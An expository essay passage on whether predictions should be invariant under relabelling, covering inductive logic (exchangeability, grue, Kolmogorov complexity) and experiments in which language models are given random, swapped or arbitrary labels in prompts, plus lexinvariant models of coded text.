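| Atom exchangeability | Atoms | "a and b are green and round"; "a and b are green but not round" |

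Swapping "positive" and "negative" is a case of strong negation, because a review that doesn't have one label has the other. With three or more labels, the corresponding principle is atom exchangeability.

Kließ and Paris (2013), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, defend such principles with the example of a coin. A toss is the same event whichever side is called "heads", so the two outcomes should have the same probability. They also argue that without predicate exchangeability, probabilities would depend on which predicates a language contains, which would give the symbols a meaning in advance. That is a good objection when the symbols have no meaning yet, but it has little force for English, whose words already have meanings.

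Symmetry requirements on a prior can be too strong, even for an agent with no background knowledge. Paris and Vencovská consider a principle that requires invariance under every symmetry of the uninterpreted language. If all predicates describe single individuals, only one prior satisfies it. With the single predicate "green", that prior gives probability 1/2 to "everything is green" and 1/2 to "nothing is green". After seeing one green emerald, an agent with this prior would be certain that everything else is green.

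### Indifference depends on the list of possibilities

Much of this rests on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that exchangeability is a special case of it. Carnap rejected the general principle because it leads to contradictions. These arise because the probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

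Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the example of 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. If every possible number of black draws is equally likely, each number from 0 to 1,000 has a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If every possible sequence is equally likely instead, the probability of exactly 500 black draws is 2.5 per cent, and 1,000 black draws are almost impossible. These are Carnap's two priors again. Each is uniform over its own set of possibilities, but only the first allows earlier draws to change the predictions for later ones.

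Merging categories causes a similar problem. Suppose an observer with a flat prior over the proportions classifies ravens as black or not black. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next is black is 11/12. If the observer instead distinguishes black, white and coloured ravens, again with a flat prior, the probability is 11/13. Rathmanner and Hutter note that regrouping a finite list of hypotheses affects indifference, although renaming them does not.

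Indifference supports invariance to names only after someone has specified the possibilities. In the film-review task, one could add the hypothesis that the labels track a review's length rather than its opinion. This would change the forecasts, but the prior would still treat "foo" and "bar" alike as long as each hypothesis had the same probability as the version with the two labels swapped.

### Grue

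Carnap's examples assume that "green" is a suitable predicate for learning from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" to show that this assumption matters. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. "Bleen" is the same with green and blue swapped.

Every green emerald examined before t is also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for the first emerald examined after t. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), induction therefore requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we may extend from observed cases to new ones, from non-projectible predicates.

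One might object that the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could make the same complaint about "green", which they would have to define as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". The translation is one-to-one in both directions:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

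Suppose a reasoner has no preference between the two vocabularies, so exchanging them leaves the joint probability of any set of observations unchanged. In terms of the original colours, the exchange is a map g that swaps green and blue for emeralds not examined before t and leaves the others alone. The evidence D consists only of green emeralds examined before t, so gD = D. The equivariance result of the previous section then gives

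p(next is blue | D) = p(next is green | D)

If these are the only two colours, each has a probability of 1/2, however many green emeralds D contains, so the reasoner cannot project "green" or "grue". Anyone who expects the next emerald to be green must have a prior that favours one vocabulary over the other.

This doesn't refute invariance under relabelling, because g replaces "green" with "blue" in some places and not in others, whereas relabelling a prompt changes a label everywhere it occurs. The equivalent of g in a prompt would be a pair of labels that exchange meanings after the fourth example. A predictor that gave this the same prior probability as constant labels would learn nothing from four examples about the fifth. Anna treats heads and tails alike but still learns, because each of her hypotheses gives the coin a fixed bias. Grue therefore rules out invariance under every one-to-one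 translation, but not under consistent renaming.

Goodman replied that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have projected it far more often. He held that entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, not to its spelling, so a known synonym for "green" would inherit it. On this view, a prior should not treat familiar and unfamiliar classes alike, and a new word has no advantage until the reasoner has worked out what it refers to. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the problem. One worry is that a history of use explains why people project "green" without showing that they are right to do so.

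Another reply, surveyed in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006), is that grue is an unnatural property and that induction is reliable only for natural ones. On this view, the asymmetry lies in the world rather than the vocabulary, so a prior should favour greenness over grueness whatever they are called. Consistent renaming is harmless as long as the reasoner can tell which property each name stands for. This reply seems to fit the intuition behind relabelling invariance best, but it requires an account of which properties are natural.

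According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap held that the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis is always relative to a language, and that choosing between a language with "green" and one with "grue" is a practical question. On this view, symmetry is a rule for reasoning within a language and cannot be used to choose one.

### Description length

Simplicity is a reason to prefer "all emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are grue" only in some languages. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that the grue hypothesis is simpler if "grue" and "bleen" are the basic predicates. A language-independent measure of simplicity would avoid this problem, and Kolmogorov complexity comes close to being one.

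The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a programming language U, this is

C_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A universal language can simulate any other language V after a fixed prefix v, so that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. Adding v to the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, and therefore

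C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v|

The prefix depends on the two languages but not on x. If V is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem.

The constant can be large. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits matters little for the complexity of *War and Peace*, but it can overwhelm the evidence in a short prompt.

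Rathmanner and Hutter recommend a universal prior that gives a hypothesis of complexity K a probability of 2^−K, with complexity defined so that the probabilities sum to at most one. An extra 300 bits of complexity divides a hypothesis's probability by about 10^90. If each example supplies one bit of evidence in its favour, it takes 300 examples to offset this. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any natural choice of language will do in practice, but they acknowledge that choosing one remains an open problem.

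They also describe the universal prior as approximately invariant under renaming, because a renamed hypothesis needs a description no longer than the original plus instructions for the renaming, apart from a constant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it takes about 31 bits to specify which two tokens to swap. That is tiny compared with a long text, but it can change the prior probability by a factor of two billion, so the approximation is rather loose for a short prompt.

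### Familiar words and invented symbols

A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before it reads a prompt. Carnap's later work allows for such earlier learning by distinguishing credibility, how plausible a hypothesis is before any evidence, from credence, what a person believes after evidence has come in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he required symmetry only of credibility and accepted that an asymmetric credence may be rational.

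If Anna starts with a flat prior over the coin's bias and sees seven heads and one tail, her posterior is Beta(8, 2), which is Tom's prior. Tom's prior may simply reflect eight earlier tosses like these. Anna's forecasts would still be equivariant if someone swapped the names "heads" and "tails" in all her tosses, including those eight. Swapping the names only in later tosses is a different test, and her forecasts should not be equivariant under that swap.

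If a prior is symmetric at the start of training, renaming words in both the training text and the prompt would rename the predictions, but renaming them in the prompt alone need not. Ordinary text associates "positive" with praise, so a prior learned from it should assign a higher probability to the word marking praise than criticism in a set of film reviews. A model that didn't do this would be failing to use evidence from its training text. The probability should also depend on context, since in a medical report "positive" often means that a test has found a disease.

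So equal confidence after a swap is the wrong requirement for meaningful words. It is more reasonable to ask that the preference be no stronger than the text supports, and that examples can overturn it. In the two-hypothesis model of the film reviews, the prior of 0.98 for the usual reading amounts to 5.6 bits, and each swapped example supplies 3.2 bits against it, so two examples were enough to overturn it. A prior of 0.9999 would take five examples to overturn.

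Newly invented symbols are different because nothing in ordinary text favours one pairing of symbols and meanings over another. If an experimenter makes up the labels "dreb" and "sulp" and tosses a coin to decide which one marks praise, each pairing should have a prior of 1/2, and the demand for equivariance applies in full. A predictor that gives one pairing a probability of 0.9 without evidence has an average extra log loss of 0.74 bits when predicting the pairing.

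There is still some disagreement about why the demand applies. Huttegger contrasts the early Carnap, who thought that rationality requires symmetry under ignorance, with the statistician Bruno de Finetti, for whom symmetry is a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation. The experimenter who tossed the coin has such knowledge, but the model has this information only if the prompt mentions the toss. On de Finetti's view, a model that favours one pairing is not necessarily irrational, though it is inconsistent if it also treats the symbols as interchangeable. This disagreement matters less for judging predictions, because the preference lowers accuracy on either view.

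Many labels fall between these two cases. Programmers use "foo" and "bar" as placeholders, usually in that order, which might be a reason to expect "foo" for whichever class comes first, but not for praise. Data sets often use 1 for the favourable class and 0 for the other, so although these digits look as arbitrary as "foo" and "bar", swapping them is more like swapping "positive" and "negative" than like swapping "dreb" and "sulp".

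## Replacing the label words

Researchers have changed the labels in prompts in three main ways: drawing them at random, swapping them with one another, and replacing them with symbols unrelated to the task. All three are often cited in arguments about whether language models learn from examples at all. But a Bayesian model would respond differently to each, and drawing labels at random is not a relabelling.

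| Change | "A warm, funny film." | "Two hours of boredom." | Reversible? | Prior over the pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | positive or negative, by coin toss | positive or negative, by coin toss | No | Favours the usual meanings |
| Swapped labels | negative | positive | Yes | Favours the usual meanings, which are now wrong |
| Arbitrary labels | foo | bar | Yes | Close to symmetric |

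A Bayesian model should therefore show a shrinking gap with swapped labels and almost none with arbitrary ones.

With random labels there is no new rule to learn, so experimenters score the answers against the original labels. The test then measures how much a model relies on prior knowledge. Suppose half of the random labels match the usual meanings. In the two-hypothesis model of the film reviews, the matches and mismatches cancel, and the usual reading keeps its prior probability of 0.98. The correct label for a new review then has a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after correct labels. Random labels would therefore barely lower the probability that a Bayesian model with a strong prior assigns to the correct answer.

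### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels lowered real models' scores only slightly too. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters (GPT-3), on as many as 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. They ran each model with a direct method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the text, and a channel method, which compares the probabilities of the text given each label. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

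Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout of the prompt. When they used random English words as labels, the direct method scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the task's own set. This was not a relabelling either, because they paired the words with the texts at random, so even a perfect learner could not have worked out which word stood for which class.

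They also tried making every label in the examples wrong. In a task with two labels, this is the same as swapping the labels, except that they still scored answers against the original ones. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on in-context learning, kept 92 per cent of the benefit that correct examples had given it, so the swap had little effect on it.

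Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim that labels hardly matter. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the context window's limit. They also measured the log likelihood of the labels, which reflects a model's confidence as well as its choice. Random labels lowered the average log likelihood of the largest model, Llama 2 70B, on all nine tasks, by 0.04 to 0.80. On film reviews, random labels had little effect on the accuracy of most of the Falcon models but made their log likelihoods clearly worse.

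Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, mostly used 16 examples although the effect grows with more, and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. Some of their tasks may also have been so hard that the models were close to guessing even with correct labels.

The two sets of results are compatible with a single Bayesian model. We can add a third hypothesis to the film-review example, that someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin, and give it a prior of 0.01, with 0.97 for the usual reading and 0.02 for the swapped one. If half of the labels match the usual meanings, the probability of the correct label for a new review is 0.86 after four examples and 0.51 after 16. The model's confidence falls, but its accuracy doesn't change, because the usual reading remains more probable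 than the swapped one and the model still chooses the same label for every review.

Changing the labels sometimes lowers real models' accuracy. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) reports that shuffling the labels hurt performance more as the number of examples grew, and more in the larger model. Scores stayed well above chance, perhaps because the label names carried information.

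Kossen and colleagues also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in training. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and the Llama 2 models improved with more examples. Language models can therefore learn a new pairing of texts and labels from a prompt, so it is reasonable to ask how they handle a relabelled one.

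### Swapped and unrelated labels across model sizes

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) compared small and large models from five families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They used seven classification tasks, with 16 examples per class and 100 test items per task. In the two-label tasks, they flipped an increasing share of the example labels. Flipping half of them is equivalent to using random labels, and flipping all of them swaps the two labels.

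Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the swap perfectly would score close to zero. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent when every label was flipped. It was therefore right at most 77.5 per cent of the time under the swapped labels, a relabelling gap of at least 12.8 points. At least one PaLM model scored 31 per cent, so it followed the swap at most 69 per cent of the time. Small models mostly stayed at or above chance, and so did every size of GPT-3.

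Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meanings of labels emerges in large models. Kossen and colleagues think this overstates the difference, since small models also respond to swapped labels and large ones do not fully overcome their preferences. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipping test with 16 examples, on models with and without instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). Flipped labels again affected larger models more. The paper treats this as sensitivity to noise, although flipped labels could also be a deliberate convention.

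Wei and colleagues also replaced the natural labels with "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On two of the harder tasks, recognising whether one sentence follows from another and detecting hate speech, two smaller models from OpenAI's Codex family scored near chance, while the largest scored above 80 per cent.

Almost every model did better with "foo" and "bar" than with swapped labels. The largest difference was 74 points, for the medium-sized text-curie-001 on film reviews. Since this model could learn an unfamiliar pairing from the examples, its failure on the swapped labels must have come mainly from the meanings of the words, as one would expect from an asymmetric prior. The evidence is weaker for the smallest models because many of them failed at both tasks.

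Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels, with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest version, but the instruction-tuned models never followed swapped labels more than half of the time. Both results make sense if tuning on natural labels with their usual meanings strengthens the prior for those meanings as well as the ability to learn from examples.

### Recognising a task and learning one

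Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two abilities behind these results in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the texts and labels in the prompt, without using how they are paired, and applying what the model already knows. Task learning means learning a new pairing from the examples. Random labels allow only task recognition. To test task learning, Pan and colleagues used numbers, letters or symbols as labels.

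Their experiments covered 16 datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, even models of 350 million parameters scored above chance, but accuracy did not improve with model size or more examples. With arbitrary labels, accuracy improved with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with natural ones. Numbers and letters worked better as labels than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common in training text.

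The result for GPT-3 is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that the same model lost a lot of accuracy with "foo" and "bar". The tasks, labels and prompts all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Pan and colleagues also left the task description out of their prompts with arbitrary labels, so the difference between their natural and arbitrary conditions is not purely a relabelling gap.

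Task recognition and task learning are both compatible with Bayesian inference. Task recognition relies on the prior over familiar tasks, while task learning requires the prior to give some probability to unfamiliar pairings of inputs and labels. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

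### Reversing a pair of arbitrary labels

The cleanest test of relabelling invariance runs every item twice with the same two arbitrary labels. In one version, "foo" marks praise and "bar" marks complaint, and the other version swaps them. The reviews, their order and the layout stay the same. If the examples are balanced, both versions contain the same tokens equally often, so a difference in results cannot come from the rarity of a label or the difficulty of learning an unfamiliar word. Comparing "positive" with "foo" doesn't rule out these causes, because it changes the label's meaning and frequency at once.

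At least two studies have used a version of this test. Kossen and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with A and B in one condition and with B and A in the other. The models learned both assignments about equally easily. They learned these arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual labels but faster than the usual labels with their meanings swapped, which is the order a Bayesian model would predict.

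On code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model, Wei and colleagues reversed four kinds of label: "foo" and "bar", numbers, letters, and the names of fruit. They used 16 examples per class and up to 250 test items per task. Accuracy stayed about the same in most cases. The digits 0 and 1 are doubtful as arbitrary labels, since Pan and colleagues found that "0" tends to be associated with the negative class. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the association, but note that reversing the digits did not always reduce accuracy as much as reversing natural labels.

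Among the experiments on labels, these results give the strongest support for relabelling invariance. But both studies compare averages, which can hide one kind of asymmetry. Suppose a model tends to answer "foo" whatever the review says. When "foo" marks praise, the model labels 95 per cent of favourable reviews and 75 per cent of unfavourable ones correctly. When "foo" marks complaint, the two figures swap. With equal numbers of each kind of review, the average is 85 per cent both times, even though the accuracy on each kind has changed by 20 points.

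The averages are therefore good evidence that the models had no strong bias toward one pairing, such as "A" with complaint, but they do not rule out a bias toward one of the tokens. To detect a token bias, an experimenter would have to compare the two predictions for each review after translating them back.

Pan and colleagues avoided the problem of biased labels differently, by drawing a new random assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. This stops a lucky pairing from inflating the average accuracy, but it also combines the results from both directions, so a model that scored 95 per cent in one direction and 65 per cent in the other would appear to score 80.

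### Swapped labels in small open models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using one to eight examples. It concludes that models of this size cannot learn swapped labels from a few examples, based mainly on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. However, this rate counts only answers that are correct under both the original and the swapped labels. The swap changes every label, so no answer can meet that condition, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the swap perfectly.

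The accuracy figures are more informative. The table shows them for film reviews, with answers to the swapped prompts translated back into the original labels.

| Model | Usual labels, 8 examples (%) | Swapped labels, 1 example (%) | Swapped labels, 8 examples (%) | Relabelling gap at 8 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 21.5 | 62.6 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 13.4 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
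| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 23.9 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 7.7 | 47.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 16.0 | 33.1 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 9.9 | 37.0 | 56.1 |

The gaps are large, but every model followed the swap more often with eight examples than with one, and two of them followed it more than half of the time. Most of the curves were still rising steeply when the experiment stopped. The results therefore show that eight examples are too few for most of these models, but not that the models cannot learn the swap.

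The base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the swap more often than the instruction-tuned version on four of the five tasks with two labels. On hate speech, for instance, the base version followed it 65 per cent of the time with eight examples, compared with 46 per cent for the instruction-tuned version.

Swaps among more than two labels were harder. In a news task, Krishna Kumar rotated four topic labels, so that "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. With eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the shifted label 21 per cent of the time, slightly less than chance, and the original label 44 per cent of the time. Eight examples contain only two per topic on average, and four labels allow many more possible pairings than two.

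The prompts also told the models to classify each review as "POS" or "NEG" according to its sentiment. This instruction supports the usual meanings, so a Bayesian model should count it as evidence against the swap. A prompt without it would be a fairer test of how much the examples alone can change the models' answers.

### Many examples

Eight examples are few by current standards, and more of them do help. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled how preferences change as a prompt grows. Most of their experiments used up to 128 examples that gave a model an unusual persona, but one used financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" permuted. They described the odds of the new behaviour after N examples with the formula

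log odds = log prior odds + γ · N^(1−α)

where γ is the strength of the evidence and α is how quickly additional examples lose their value. Both are fitted to the model's behaviour. For exact Bayesian updating on independent examples, α would on average be zero, and the log odds would grow in proportion to N. With α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

With permuted labels, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. This figure covers runs in which the researchers also pushed the network's internal activations towards or away from the permuted labels. The model needed substantially more examples to learn the permutation than to adopt a persona. The result supports the idea that examples gradually outweigh a prior, but it is weaker evidence for exact updating because the formula adds a discount on later examples to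 Bayes' rule.

Kossen and colleagues are more pessimistic. The models they tested learned swapped labels well enough to beat chance, but their predictions stayed less certain than with the usual labels. For Llama 2 70B, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels) was higher with swapped labels on all nine tasks, by 0.10 to 1.00, even when examples filled the context window. Because the curves had levelled off, the researchers concluded that examples cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

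The two results may not conflict, because a slowly rising curve like those Bigelow and colleagues describe can look flat over a limited range. Telling a slow rise from a plateau would require prompts with several hundred swapped examples and a measure of confidence as well as accuracy. A fixed prior should lose its influence as independent evidence accumulates, so a permanent gap would need another explanation.

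Kossen and colleagues also changed the labels partway through a prompt. One version put the usual labels first and the swapped ones second, another reversed the order, and a third alternated the two. Once each version contained equal numbers of both, a model that treated the examples as exchangeable would have made the same prediction in all three. The language models instead favoured the labels closer to the final question. This could be reasonable if conventions sometimes change within a document, because recent examples are then a better guide to the current convention.

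Telling the model about the swap is another way to overcome the prior. Kossen and colleagues found that such instructions helped when the prompt contained few examples but made no difference once it contained enough. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, swapped "Yes" and "No" in a task about following directions. Gemma 2 models learned this poorly from examples in the prompt alone and did better after fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The fine-tuned models did considerably better when they were told, in both training and testing, that all answers were flipped.

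### Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels

A more general remedy is to fine-tune a model on many classification tasks with random symbols in place of the natural labels. The model then has to use the examples in the prompt to infer what each symbol means. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) introduced this method.

Instruction tuning had weakened the models' ability to follow swapped labels, and symbol tuning restored it at every model size tested. On average, symbol-tuned models followed swapped labels as well as or better than models that were only pretrained. The tuning data contained no swapped labels, so this ability had carried over from arbitrary symbols to meaningful words. Symbol tuning had a smaller effect on ordinary performance. Bornschein and colleagues quote an average accuracy of 84.4 per cent on 11 language tasks for the largest symbol-tuned model,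 a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, compared with 82.2 per cent without symbol tuning.

On the Bayesian account, symbol tuning rewards a symmetric prior over the symbols used as labels, because if every symbol is equally likely to stand for every class in the training data, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss treats the symbols alike. This explains less clearly why tuning would weaken the prior for words such as "positive", which never appear as labels in the tuning data. The model may learn a broader rule, that labels in a prompt mean whatever the examples imply.

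Symbol tuning is useful for studying the relabelling gap because it changes the model's training on labels without changing its architecture. If the gap shrinks, the architecture alone cannot have fixed its size. This wouldn't show that the original gap was reasonable, since fine-tuning can alter a faulty computation as well as a prior.

### Other architectures and newer models

Almost all of these experiments used transformers, which use attention to compare tokens across the prompt. State-space models process the text in sequence and compress it into a running internal state, and hybrid models combine the two methods. If label sensitivity came from attention alone, state-space models should behave differently.

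In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2) and two hybrids (Hymba and Zamba2), all with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used 16 text-understanding datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment and hate speech classification, with 4 to 32 examples. They swapped labels by consistently replacing each one with another from the same set, in both the examples and the scoring.

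All seven models did better on the swapped task with examples than without. The transformers improved the most as the number of examples grew, but the learning curves had a similar shape in every architecture. Mamba2 and Zamba2 were unusual in that correct examples with the usual labels barely helped them, while swapped examples clearly did.

That contrast depends partly on where the models start. Without examples, a model tends to give the original label, which counts as wrong under the swap, so there is more room to improve. A gain over this baseline shows that a model uses the pairing, but not that it follows the swap most of the time. Wang and colleagues also found, contrary to Min and colleagues, that accuracy with the original labels depended strongly on how many examples were correctly labelled, even in these small models.

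The most recent evidence also comes from small models. Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied arbitrary and flipped labels in models from a single family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the preference for a word's usual meaning does not come from the parts of the network that read the examples.

A search of papers from 2026 found no label-swap test on that year's frontier models, and the older results do not clearly predict how they would behave. Larger models followed swapped labels more readily, but instruction tuning made models follow them less readily, and frontier models have had far more training after pretraining than the models in these experiments. Many frontier models can also reason in writing before they answer. Such a model might notice that the labels are reversed, state the new rule and apply it, so a small gap in its final answers would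 not show that its immediate next-token predictions are equivariant.

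## Replacing the input words with a reversible code

Swapping two label words leaves the film reviews readable. If a code also replaces the words in the reviews, a reader has to work out what the words mean as well as what the task is. Even an ideal Bayesian reader can do this only gradually, but the delay can worsen its predictions only by a limited amount.

### Averaging over codes

Suppose a reader knows a language perfectly, in the sense of knowing the probability p of every text, but receives a text in which someone has replaced each symbol according to an unknown code. A code c is a permutation of the vocabulary, and c⁻¹ undoes it. If all codes are equally likely in advance, the probability of the coded text is

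p′(x₁, …, xₙ) = average over all codes c of p(c⁻¹(x₁), …, c⁻¹(xₙ))

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) studied this mixture in *Lexinvariant Language Models*. They call a language model lexinvariant if it gives a text and all its coded versions the same probability, a property D'Angelo and colleagues call label symmetry. For example, a lexinvariant model of letters must give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability. The mixture is lexinvariant for any language because its prior gives every code the same probability, and its predictions are therefore equivariant.

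The mixture's prediction of the next symbol combines two calculations:

p′(next | text) = Σ p(c⁻¹(next) | c⁻¹(text)) · P(c | text)

The sum runs over all codes c. The factor p(c⁻¹(next) | c⁻¹(text)) is ordinary prediction applied to the text decoded with c. The factor P(c | text) is the posterior probability of c. A reader of coded text therefore predicts language and infers the code at the same time.

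Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a language that has only two letters and two equally probable texts, "babbbb" and "ababab". One code changes nothing and the other swaps the letters, so the reader may receive any of four strings, each with probability 1/4.

| String received | Original text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ababab | ababab | no change |
| abaaaa | babbbb | letters swapped |
| babbbb | babbbb | no change |
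| bababa | ababab | letters swapped |

After "aba", someone who knows that the text is not in code is certain that "b" comes next. The mixture gives "a" and "b" a probability of 1/2 each, because "aba" could also be the start of "babbbb" with the letters swapped. If the fourth letter is "b", only "ababab" remains possible, and the mixture predicts the last two letters with certainty.

Not knowing the code adds exactly one bit to the reader's loss here, all of it on the fourth letter. The first three letters add nothing, even though the reader has not yet learned which letter is which, because uncertainty about a code affects the loss only when the possible codes lead to different predictions.

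### The price of an unknown code

A vocabulary of d symbols has d! codes (d factorial, or d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and the mixture gives the right one a weight of 1/d!. Even if every other code made the text impossible, its probability under the mixture would still be 1/d! of its probability for a reader who knew the code. This limits the extra log loss over the entire text:

extra log loss ≤ log₂(d!) bits

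| Symbols that the code rearranges | Maximum total cost (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 label words | 1 |
| 26 letters | 88 |
| 128 keyboard and control characters | 716 |
| 32,000 tokens | about 433,000 |

The actual number of bits needed is usually lower, because the reader only has to work out the code for symbols that occur in the text. A passage with 200 different tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 requires at most about 3,000 bits. The reader also doesn't need to distinguish between symbols that behave alike.

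The limit doesn't grow with the length of the text. An extra 88 bits averages 0.88 bits per letter over 100 letters but less than 0.01 over 10,000, so an ideal reader does worse on coded text at first and then catches up. A few examples are enough for this when there are only two labels, but if the code covers a language model's full vocabulary, an ordinary prompt may end long before the reader catches up.

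The uncertainty that a code adds is easiest to calculate when the prompt contains a dictionary for it. In one of their artificial tasks, Agarwal and colleagues used a random code over 20 symbols and revealed it one pair at a time. Before the k-th pair, 20 − k + 1 substitutes remain, so an ideal predictor has log₂(20 − k + 1) bits of uncertainty. This falls from 4.3 bits for the first pair to one bit for the nineteenth, and totals log₂(20!), or 61 bits, over all the pairs. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters learned to match the ideal predictions almost perfectly, with an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats for new pairs on codes it had not seen in training.

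Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, set a similar task with letters. The prompt contains pairs of coded and plain text, and the model has to decode a new word. Coded film reviews come without such pairs, so a model has to infer the code from how often symbols occur, which ones appear together and which labels they go with.

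Huang and colleagues proved that an ideal reader can do this in any language. Their theorem compares the mixture p′ with the true probabilities p at each of the first T symbols, adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities of all possible next symbols. The average of these sums is at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ, if

T ≥ (d / ε⁴) · polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ)

where polylog stands for a factor that grows only as a power of logarithms. The length needed is therefore almost proportional to the size of the vocabulary, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by at least 16.

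The proof treats each of the d! codes as a forecaster. Bayes' rule increases the weight of the forecasters that gave the observed symbol a high probability. This is the same as a standard algorithm for combining forecasts, which has a known limit on how much worse it can do than any single forecaster. The limit depends on log(d!), which is at most d log d, so it grows nearly in proportion to d.

The theorem is very loose as a practical estimate. With 128 characters and an average error of 0.1, d/ε⁴ is 1.28 million characters, before the logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the reader knows the language perfectly, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a trained network.

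The mixture has no relabelling gap, because it treats plain text as one more coded text, and its uncertainty about the code raises its loss equally in both cases. A reader of ordinary text should not treat the two alike, since almost none of that text is in code. Suppose the reader gives a probability of 0.99 to plain text and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the codes for 26 letters. Compared with knowing the code in advance, this adds at most about 0.01 bits to the reader's total loss on plain text and about 95 bits on coded text. Like Tom with his asymmetric prior for the coin, this reader has a large relabelling gap at first, but predicts ordinary text much better than the mixture does.

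### A language model without fixed names

Huang and colleagues also built a network to approximate the mixture. A language model normally stores a learned vector for each token, but theirs draws a new random vector for every token at the start of each text and uses it wherever that token occurs. A token's vector therefore contains no information about its identity, but the network can still detect which positions hold the same token. Renaming the tokens only exchanges one set of random vectors for another, so the model is lexinvariant on average over the random draws. Işık and Li later built this kind of symmetry into a transformer that ignores the names of variables.

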